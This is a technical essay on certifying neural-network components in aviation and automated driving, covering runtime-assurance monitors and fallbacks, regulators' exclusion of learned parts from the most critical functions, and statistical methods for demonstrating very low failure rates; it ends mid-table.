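Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the second edition, explain that these parts need the same assurance level as the function itself, which is Level B in the taxiing example. Runtime assurance therefore keeps the same standard of evidence but applies it to short programs with written requirements, which DO-178C suits well. The monitor also needs a trustworthy source of position, so it can't use the network's own estimate. Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the verified parts or keep them from running on time, which matters if they share a computer.

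ASTM also requires developers to work out the system's coverage by identifying the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and those in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only where the two overlap. If a hangar blocks satellite signals on part of a taxiway and the monitor has no other source of position, the developers have to add another monitor or exclude that stretch.

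This core case does not include the network's weights, training data or development records. ASTM wants manufacturers to be able to update the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. This would be a major advantage for a learned component, because retraining invalidates some of the evidence about the old network but does not affect the evidence about the brakes.

The quality of the network still matters, and ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. Suppose the network steers the aircraft towards the edge of the safe area once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to stop it once in 10,000 such cases. The aircraft then leaves the safe area once in ten million hours, which is the target in the example. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 failure-free hours and the second with about 30,000 successful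 interventions, each at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating the target by testing the network alone would take 30 million hours. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor and fallback are no more likely to fail when the network does.

A compiler can introduce errors into even a short, correctly written monitor. Engineers at NASA write monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into the C code that runs on the vehicle. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C code gives the same outputs as the original for all inputs. While testing the tool on Copilot's own examples, they found several compiler bugs, including memory errors. One bug made a function that returns the sign of a number give 1 for zero instead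 of 0. The developers have since fixed these bugs. Such a proof shows that the code matches the rule engineers wrote, but not that the rule itself, such as braking at 2.5 metres, is right.

The fallback doesn't always have to be verified in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified program, even another neural network, proposes recovery paths. A verified monitor simulates each new path and accepts it only if it stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If the program doesn't produce an acceptable path, the system follows the last one that passed. Safety therefore depends more on the monitor and on the vehicle model it uses for the simulation.

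### A badly trained network on the runway

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace reports a demonstration with a real taxiing network, carried out under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The network estimated the centreline's position from camera images. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task, with about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters.

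Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one calculated the distance from satellite measurements of speed. If that was unavailable or less accurate, the system used a conventional vision program that looked for the painted line. If both failed, it used measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. Another program compared the camera images with the training data, which helped determine when the system could return to normal operation.

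The accelerometer monitor is useful only for a short time. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure), the position error grows to half a metre in 10 seconds and reaches the 2.5-metre threshold in about 22 seconds.

The monitors could command normal speed, a lower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The team used formal specifications to generate the programs that chose between the monitors and between the commands, and these programs came with proofs that they were correct.

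To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. This shows that the architecture can contain a defective network, at least for a defect the team chose. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how reliable the system would be in service.

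The team next worked on collision avoidance, with a conventional avoidance program as the fallback. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 paper in which Cofer and others reported a flight test of a collision avoidance network with runtime assurance.

### False alarms and the price of caution

A monitor that intervenes too early can also be dangerous, because an aircraft that stops needlessly on a runway is a hazard to others. Suppose the taxiing monitor's position readings can be wrong by half a metre. To be sure of braking by the time the aircraft is 2.5 metres from the line, the monitor must brake when the reading reaches 2 metres. If it checks only distance, it might then stop an aircraft that is 1.6 metres out and already returning to the line.

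Frequent checks can cause many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. If the monitor checks the position ten times a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it stops the aircraft needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each taxi for 200 hours a year would have 7,200 needless stops a year. Requiring three alarming readings in a row would prevent nearly all of these if the errors were independent, but fewer in practice, because a reflected satellite signal can distort readings for several seconds. This requirement would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, which lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 2.3 metres.

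The developers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about false alarms that they ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements, second only to "do no harm". One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where false alarms matter little but failing to detect a person matters a great deal. The taxiing aircraft falls in between, since a needless stop is mostly an inconvenience on an empty taxiway but could be dangerous on a busy runway.

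Another problem is rapid switching, or chattering. If the monitor returns control to a faulty network as soon as the aircraft is back within 2.5 metres of the line, the network may steer it straight out again, and the brakes will go on and off repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by latching the fallback, which then stays in control until a stricter condition is met, such as the aircraft being within 1 metre of the line or the pilot giving permission. Latching makes the interruption longer. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers prevent chattering and set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

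A safety filter avoids abrupt switching by adjusting the network's command as little as safety allows. The taxiing rule e ≤ 5 − 2.5u can also be written as a limit on drift:

u ≤ 0.4 × (5 − e)

At 2.5 metres from the line, the aircraft may drift outwards at up to 1 metre per second. At 4 metres the limit is 0.4 metres per second, and at 5 metres it is zero. A filter would correct the steering just enough to respect this limit, if the steering can respond quickly enough. Control engineers call such a condition a control barrier function. The filter needs more computing than a switch does, and it also needs a good model of how the aircraft responds to steering. Developers have to verify both the computation and the model.

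Even a perfect monitor reduces performance somewhat. On a taxiway where the limit is 3 metres instead of 5, the same calculation gives a threshold of half a metre, and a network with errors of up to half a metre would keep triggering the monitor. Halving the speed would raise the threshold to 2.1 metres and let the system work, but the aircraft would take twice as long to reach the runway.

### Recent designs for spacecraft, drones and cars

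Spacecraft already have a crude form of runtime assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the spacecraft stops its normal work, charges its batteries and tries to contact the ground. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes work on more graduated interventions. These use both switches and filters to let a spacecraft continue its mission after the main controller issues an unsafe command.

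In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network learns to imitate an established method for planning manoeuvres close to another spacecraft, for tasks such as refuelling or removing debris. The network runs on board with a filter that guarantees the network's commands respect the safety limits. The measure of error used in training also includes the filter's conditions, presumably so that the filter has less to correct. As with the quadrotor proofs, the guarantee holds only if the mathematical model is close enough to the real vehicle.

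A comparison on small drones is less encouraging for the classic design. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two ways of protecting a learned controller that keeps drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. Both start from the same worst-case estimate of where the drones might be. One uses the estimate to restrict the controller's actions, while the other gives it to the controller as though it were the actual situation and lets the controller respond.

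Restricting the actions brought no measurable improvement in safety, while changing the inputs reduced near collisions by 90 per cent. The restriction accounted for only one step ahead and overrode manoeuvres that the controller had learned to carry out over several steps. A filter based on the recoverable set might do better, since that set is supposed to account for everything that follows. Changing the inputs leaves the learned controller in control, so it does not provide the guarantee that made the Simplex architecture attractive, and an approver would need evidence that the controller responds well to worst-case inputs.

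Other designers put monitors at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with separate monitors for stability, guidance, route and mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a monitor above the usual checks for collisions and road boundaries. The new monitor checks whether a high-level command would leave the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A command can fail this check even if it is safe for the next few seconds.

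Monitors can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a system that handles the most urgent threat first may make it pull up and cross the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues note that a combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify individually, but the program that chooses between them needs closer scrutiny.

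*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern to engineering simulations, space operations and air traffic. In the system it describes, learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics models make the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that built the system. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that ran to a stable result rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the checks would stop a dangerous action. *GURU* also states that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance now requires this pattern, although the documents it cites include a proposed rule and a standard still in development.

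Zheng and colleagues treat the Simplex architecture as the last layer of a larger safety case. Testing shows how the learned component fails and helps set the monitor's thresholds, and formal verification supplies the monitors and limits. This approach seems more realistic than relying on the monitor alone, since someone has to measure how often the monitor will have to intervene.

### When no simple fallback exists

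Runtime assurance needs a safe state that the fallback can reach. Cars can stop, helicopters can land, fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear area, and spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The right fallback may change during a manoeuvre. Early in a take-off, an aircraft can brake, but once too little runway remains to stop, the only safe option is to continue into the air. Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off as a further problem for runtime assurance.

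This approach also needs a simple way to tell when to use the fallback, and Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for the taxiing aircraft, because the monitor needs less accuracy than the steering does. An estimate accurate to within half a metre is enough to decide when to brake, though it might be too rough or intermittent to steer by. A monitor whose estimate could be wrong by 2.5 metres would have to stop an aircraft that appeared to be exactly on the line.

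Object detection is much harder to monitor. If Daedalean's traffic detector misses a glider that transmits no signal, a monitor can raise the alarm only if it detects the glider independently. A simple, verified program that could do so reliably would make the network largely unnecessary. Rules can catch some false detections, such as an object that jumps 200 metres between two images, but they can't reveal an object that the network never reported. Radar could help where it is available and can detect the object. Otherwise, designers can limit the damage from a missed object, for example by requiring the aircraft to taxi slowly enough to stop within a simple sensor's range. In flight, where the aircraft can't stop, approval would still depend on evidence about the network itself.

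## Keeping learned parts out of the most critical functions

If no simple fallback exists and the evidence about a network is too weak, designers can leave the network out and accept lower performance. Supporters of the restrictive view want this to be the rule for any function whose failure could kill many people.

Supporters of this restriction argue that an approver can come to trust a component either by watching it work or by examining how it works. For the most critical functions, the accepted failure rate is so low that no feasible amount of observation can establish it, so trust in conventional software comes mostly from examination. Nobody can examine the weights of a large network as reviewers examine code, which leaves the approver without either kind of evidence. This argument applies even if the network is excellent, because nobody could know that before it entered service.

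The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a similar position. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems "unsuitable" if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association adds that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

### A million years of testing

Two NASA researchers made the best-known case against relying on tests in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the mean time to failure, μ, follows from

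1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10⁻⁹, which gives μ ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers who run n copies at once, and replace any copy that fails, should expect to wait μ/n hours for the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. They also pointed out that stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test but a very poor estimate of the mean time to failure. If the first failure came after 10¹⁰ hours, the true mean could be anywhere from a third of that to almost twenty times as long, at 90 per cent confidence.

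Their requirement works out to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation target for catastrophic failures. With the aviation target, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large, but testing would still be infeasible for most products. Reaching 95 per cent confidence under the zero-failure rule requires three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate them.

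Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an observer should expect from a system that has never failed. In a simple version of the calculation, the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates look unlikely, and the observer gives each value a weight proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours at a given rate is e^(−λs), and averaging this over the weights gives

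P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

If an observer has no other evidence, a system that has run for 300,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 300,000 without one. To conclude that the probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is no more than 10⁻⁹, the observer needs a failure-free record of about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli give. An observer who wants to claim much more from a short record must already have good reasons for confidence, such as knowledge of the design. The restrictive view is that a neural network's design provides too few such reasons.

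### Why fixing bugs does not rescue the claim

Developers usually find a failure, fix its cause and test again, and the intervals between failures tend to grow. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend and uses it to predict how reliable the latest version is. Because the model also uses evidence from earlier versions, it seems to offer a way to avoid the enormous test.

Butler and Finelli tried the model on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On the curve they fitted, each fix divides the failure probability by about four. If the program handles ten inputs a second, as the taxiing network does, the ten-hour requirement allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the curve reaches this after 23 fixes. But testers should expect to wait 340,000 years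 for the 23rd bug to appear. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves time compared with the million-year test, but far too little to make testing practical.

The fitted curve may also be too optimistic. It assumes that each fix cuts the program's failure probability by three-quarters, but after the third fix, each further fix cut the measured probability by only about a third.

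*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In tests of one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each appear about once in 5,000 years of operation.

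Littlewood considers it a more serious problem for safety-critical software that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and the record from before the fix gives no upper limit on how bad that fault could be. He recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the fix, so the original test applies again.

This objection is probably stronger for a neural network. A programmer may fix a bug by changing a few lines, and reviewers can check what else those lines affect, but retraining can change every weight. If developers retrain the taxiing network because it misread wet tar, its behaviour on dry concrete may change too, and the old failure record is little help in predicting how.

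### Functions that run rarely

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing is slow because a real-time program handles so many inputs, and each must be almost certain to succeed. If a function handles few inputs during a mission, each may fail with a higher probability, and testers may be able to run the cases much faster than they occur in service. With K inputs per hour, a mission of t hours, an allowed failure probability P and a time R to test each input, the expected test time is

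R × K × t / P

The next table uses the same ten-hour mission and 10⁻⁹ limit, with an assumed tenth of a second per test.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The function determines how often it needs an input, so designers can't simply choose a convenient row. A flight control system needs at least about ten inputs a second. A tenth of a second per run is also optimistic, because Butler and Finelli expect slower functions to take longer per run, and testers must decide whether each answer is right. Reliability growth models don't widen the exception much. For a program with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, the wait for the last bug was still between 19 and 66 years.

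Some safety functions also have much easier reliability targets. Littlewood cites the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 independent test demands without a failure would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence, and engineers carried out extensive statistical tests on the system after licensing. The testing argument alone is therefore no reason to keep a learned component out of a function with a similar target, as long as testers can produce realistic demands and recognise wrong answers.

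### Where regulators apply the exclusion

European aviation policy already excludes learned parts from the most critical functions. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially refuse learned parts that contain Level A or B items because it had little experience of its guidance in operation, and because nobody yet had an accepted way to show compliance with several demanding objectives at the highest levels. EASA seems to regard the exclusion as temporary, since it promised to revisit the limit as experience grew and the paper sets out which objectives would apply at Levels A and B.

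EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside the learned part, so it seems a designer could not justify a lower level for the network by placing a monitor there. The monitor would have to be elsewhere in the system.

The first issue of ED-324, the draft joint standard, has the same limit for aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's plan for a second issue mentioned more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but no higher levels.

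The two limits differ for ground-based systems. Software for air traffic management has its own scale, on which level 1 is the strictest. The draft standard covers learned parts at level 2 and the less strict levels, but EASA's initial policy excludes levels 1 and 2. A developer could therefore follow the draft standard in full and still build a level 2 tool for controllers that EASA's policy excludes.

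EASA may be softening its approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a new idea, "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower a learned system's required assurance level by one if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention the exclusion of Levels A and B, so it is unclear whether EASA intends to keep it.

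If EASA adopts the idea in this form, the taxiing aircraft's network could drop from Level B to Level C, which would bring it within the scope of ED-324. The applicant would first have to show that taxiing by camera prevents more harm than it causes, which could be difficult because pilots already taxi well.

### Testing never justified conventional software either

Butler and Finelli applied their calculation to all life-critical software, including designs that run several separately written versions, so it is not specific to neural networks. They concluded that society must either accept targets that testing can reach or "give up the notion of experimental quantification", and they found neither choice appealing. Aviation has in effect chosen the second by relying on the development process for Level A software.

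Testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ for conventional flight control software either, so anyone who would exclude networks for that reason alone must also exclude that software. The restrictive view therefore depends on its other premise, which rightly holds that engineers can examine written software but not a network. For example, a program may contain a branch that runs only when two sensors fail in the same second. Testers may never trigger it, but a reviewer can read the code and work out what it does. A network could have an equally rare and dangerous response that no one would find by reading its weights.

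It is much harder to say how close examination brings conventional software to its reliability target. Littlewood concludes that the reliability that can be claimed scientifically for software is "relatively modest". Inferring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from a Level A process takes judgement, supported by a good record in service. The restrictive view gives a good reason to trust a network less than conventional software with the same test record, but it doesn't establish that the evidence for conventional software is sufficient.

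The second premise also fits some networks better than others. Proof tools can now prove or disprove properties of small collision-avoidance networks over whole regions of inputs, which is a form of examination even though nobody reads the weights. Camera networks are harder to examine this way because nobody can state in pixels what they are supposed to find. Excluding all learned components from Levels A and B ignores this difference. It would make more sense to exclude a component unless someone can state the property that safety depends on and prove that it holds throughout the operating domain. That rule would exclude the taxiing network, at least without a trustworthy model of its camera, but might admit a small network with a few numerical inputs.

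Some research for the FAA considers using learned components in the most critical functions. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses the example of a Level A system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. In its safety case, the applicant argues from stated premises that the product has certain broad properties, called "overarching properties". The paper is a research report, not an approval. Such an argument is only as strong as its premises, and a premise that the network fails less than once in a billion hours would raise the same testing problem.

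### When exclusion costs lives

The other reply is that leaving a learned component out can mean losing the safety it would have added. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. In September 2026 EASA told the conference of Asian and Pacific authorities that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. It also insisted that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

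Suppose that one type of fatal accident happens ten times per million flight hours, and that a learned system would prevent eight of the ten. Testers have run the system for three million hours without a dangerous failure, so they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would cause less than one accident per million hours. Installing it would therefore reduce the total from ten accidents per million hours to at most three. An authority that insisted on a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the system's own failures would reject it, and there would be at least seven more accidents per million hours as a result.

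The same figures are a reason against using a learned component where conventional equipment already works well. If the existing equipment really does cause a fatal accident only once in a billion hours, a learned replacement with the same test record could be up to a thousand times worse. Learned components are therefore easiest to justify for hazards that nobody handles well today, and hardest to justify for functions such as an airliner's flight controls.

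Many systems that address poorly handled hazards only advise the pilot, and their assurance levels can be low enough that the exclusion doesn't apply. Daedalean's traffic detector, for instance, is Level C. Exclusion is likely to do more harm when a system is meant to take control in an emergency. If the only pilot of a small aircraft passed out, everyone on board would probably die without a system that could land it, so even a learned system that failed in one landing out of 100 would be a great improvement. About 300 independent test landings without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was no higher than that.

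The system could also take over from a healthy pilot by mistake and crash the aircraft, and this failure would have to be extremely rare. But a short conventional program could decide when to take over, giving the network control only after the pilot missed several prompts, and engineers could develop that program to Level A. The network would then need only the reliability that 300 landings can demonstrate. A rule that excluded the network because a crash is so severe would prevent its use in the one situation where it could save the people on board.

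## Whether very rare failures can be ruled out

The case for excluding learned components from the most critical functions rests on the claim that nobody can test for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli estimated that this would take a million years, assuming that testers run the system as it would run in service and have no other evidence. It might take less time if testers use a simulator to concentrate on the conditions that cause failures, if assessors take account of what is already known about the design, or if a large fleet collects more hours than any test programme could.

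### Making rare failures common

A simulator that draws conditions as often as they occur in service spends nearly all its runs on uneventful ones. Importance sampling draws the dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in service and g(x) their probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

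where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the test draws some conditions 1,000 times too often, each failure in them counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the network steers the taxiing aircraft off the pavement only when a low sun, a wet surface and worn paint coincide. This combination occurs in one taxi run in a million, and the network fails in one in ten of those runs, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁷ per run. Testers simulate 1,000 runs and give half of them this combination, so they weight each failure by 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. They should see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷ with a typical error of 14 per cent. Plain sampling would need over 500 million runs to be as precise.

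This works because the testers knew where to look. Suppose the network also fails on seams of fresh tar, which adds another 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate, and nobody thought to make tar more common in the test. Almost every batch of 1,000 runs would then contain no tar failure and give an estimate of half the true rate, and the testers couldn't detect the mistake from the results. The method is still correct on average, but only because a very rare batch would contain one tar failure, with a weight of 2, and give an estimate 10,000 times the true rate.

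A variant called the cross-entropy method learns a good test distribution from earlier runs, though it can easily settle on the kinds of failure it found first. Ray and Thakkar point out that rare-event methods typically give a single estimate, or a confidence interval that is accurate only for very large samples, while an approver needs a limit that holds for the number of runs carried out.

Multilevel splitting requires a measure of how close a run has come to failure, but testers don't need to know which conditions are dangerous. For the taxiing aircraft, the measure could be the distance from the centreline. Suppose the chance of leaving the pavement is 10⁻⁹ per run. Testers choose nine distances, ending at the pavement edge, so that an aircraft that reaches one has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. They start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first distance. They save the state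 of each of those 100 runs at that point and start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random wind and light. They repeat this up to the ninth distance, then multiply the nine observed fractions to get about 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

The relative variance of each fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the steps are independent, the nine variances add up to about 0.081, for a relative error of 28 per cent, the square root of that sum. Plain sampling would need 1/(10⁻⁹ × 0.081), or about 12 billion runs, to match the accuracy of these 9,000. The real error is somewhat larger, since runs that start from the same saved state tend to be similar.

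Splitting works well for failures that build up gradually but offers little help with sudden ones. For example, a network could follow the centreline almost perfectly until it mistakes a seam of tar for the line and steers straight off the pavement. The first of the nine steps would then have a probability close to 10⁻⁹ and the other eight would be nearly certain, so the first 1,000 runs would show nothing. Sudden errors of this kind are a particular worry with networks that process camera images.

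### Recent simulations of road traffic

Most recent work on rare-event testing concerns automated cars. Choosing a good test distribution is harder for these cars because the danger often comes from how several road users react to one another. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to generate dangerous traffic, as in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which cites a 2023 *Nature* paper on using "dense" reinforcement learning to validate the safety of automated vehicles.

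*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios. Its developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours to run. They estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver.

That is one crash every 240 miles, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would measure a rate thousands or millions of times lower. The developers also gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore doesn't account for a camera network's mistakes, which are the main concern with a learned component.

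*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* reduces the number of tests further. It estimates an accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving in total, and presents this as a way to avoid billions of miles of driving. If 118 independent random cases all succeeded, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be about 2.5 per cent per case. Any stronger claim has to rest on how the cases were chosen and weighted. The weights come from a neural-network technique called an attention mechanism, so an approver assessing a learned driving system would also have to trust the learned model that weights the tests.

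### The simulator's failure rate and the real one

Even a perfect rare-event method estimates only how often the simulated system fails. The real failure rate is the rate from causes the simulator reproduces plus the rate from causes it leaves out. If the simulated rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but real aircraft also fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from causes missing from the simulator, the true rate is about 100 times the estimate.

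More simulation cannot put an upper limit on the rate of failures from causes that the simulator leaves out. If engineers compare the simulator with 300,000 hours of real taxiing and find that it could have produced every failure they saw, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that missing causes produce fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. To lower that limit to 10⁻⁹, they would need three billion real hours without a failure from a missing cause, and simulation was meant to avoid testing on that scale.

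Engineers can still check a simulator against reality where events are common enough to observe. In the splitting example, 300,000 real taxi runs with the network steering under a pilot's supervision should include about 30 that reach the fourth distance and three that reach the fifth. If the real counts match the simulated ones, that is useful evidence that the simulator is accurate down to a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The remaining steps would still depend on the assumption that no new factor starts to matter further from the line. This assumption is more plausible for the aircraft's motion, which follows well-understood physics, than for the network's response to pictures it has rarely or never processed.

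### Starting from what an assessor already knows

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and few people could justify a complete distribution.

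Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that the system meets its design target." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) work through an example with automated cars. The claim to support is that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than US drivers did in 2013, when the rate was p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The developers aimed for a rate ε 100 times lower, and before any road test the assessor has confidence θ that they achieved it.

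If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at the target, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

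For 95 per cent confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for starting confidence of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before testing that the target is met | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
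|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 699 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

The last row shows that an assessor's prior confidence can replace road testing, which makes the method both attractive and dangerous. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road test to claim that it is at least as safe as one.

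Strong prior confidence shortens the test by a factor of about four, but this helps much less at aviation's strictest target, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that the system meets a design target of 10⁻¹¹ needs about 750 million failure-free hours to demonstrate 10⁻⁹, instead of three billion. If only 300,000 hours are available, the assessor must start with 94.999 per cent confidence to finish with 95. The test then adds almost nothing, so approval depends on whatever justified the initial confidence.

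Prior confidence in the safety of a learned component is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified to a similar standard, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. There is hardly any such history for neural networks that process camera images in critical functions. They also suggest basing the confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the vehicle. That confidence would then apply to the whole vehicle, and the network could contribute little to it.

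The method is also demanding after a failure. To support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one death, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car meets its target needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. The assessor's prior confidence leaves open that the car is far better than its target, perhaps close to the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that Zhao and colleagues set for unavoidable hardware failures. A death would be extremely unlikely for a car that good, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car meets its target. An assessor who could also justify a lower limit nearer the target would need fewer miles.

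An assessment meant to be conservative can turn out to be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the worst for another, such as the expected failure rate, and that reusing it makes the second answer too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar problem with coarse logs, which may record that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They show that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

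Even with detailed logs, when a monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive, but their own calculations assume that the resulting labels are right.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. As Zhao and colleagues report it, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The distance comes from setting that rate equal to 3/n, the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate after n miles without a death.

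Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost exactly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using the methods of Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by company researchers that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

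| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
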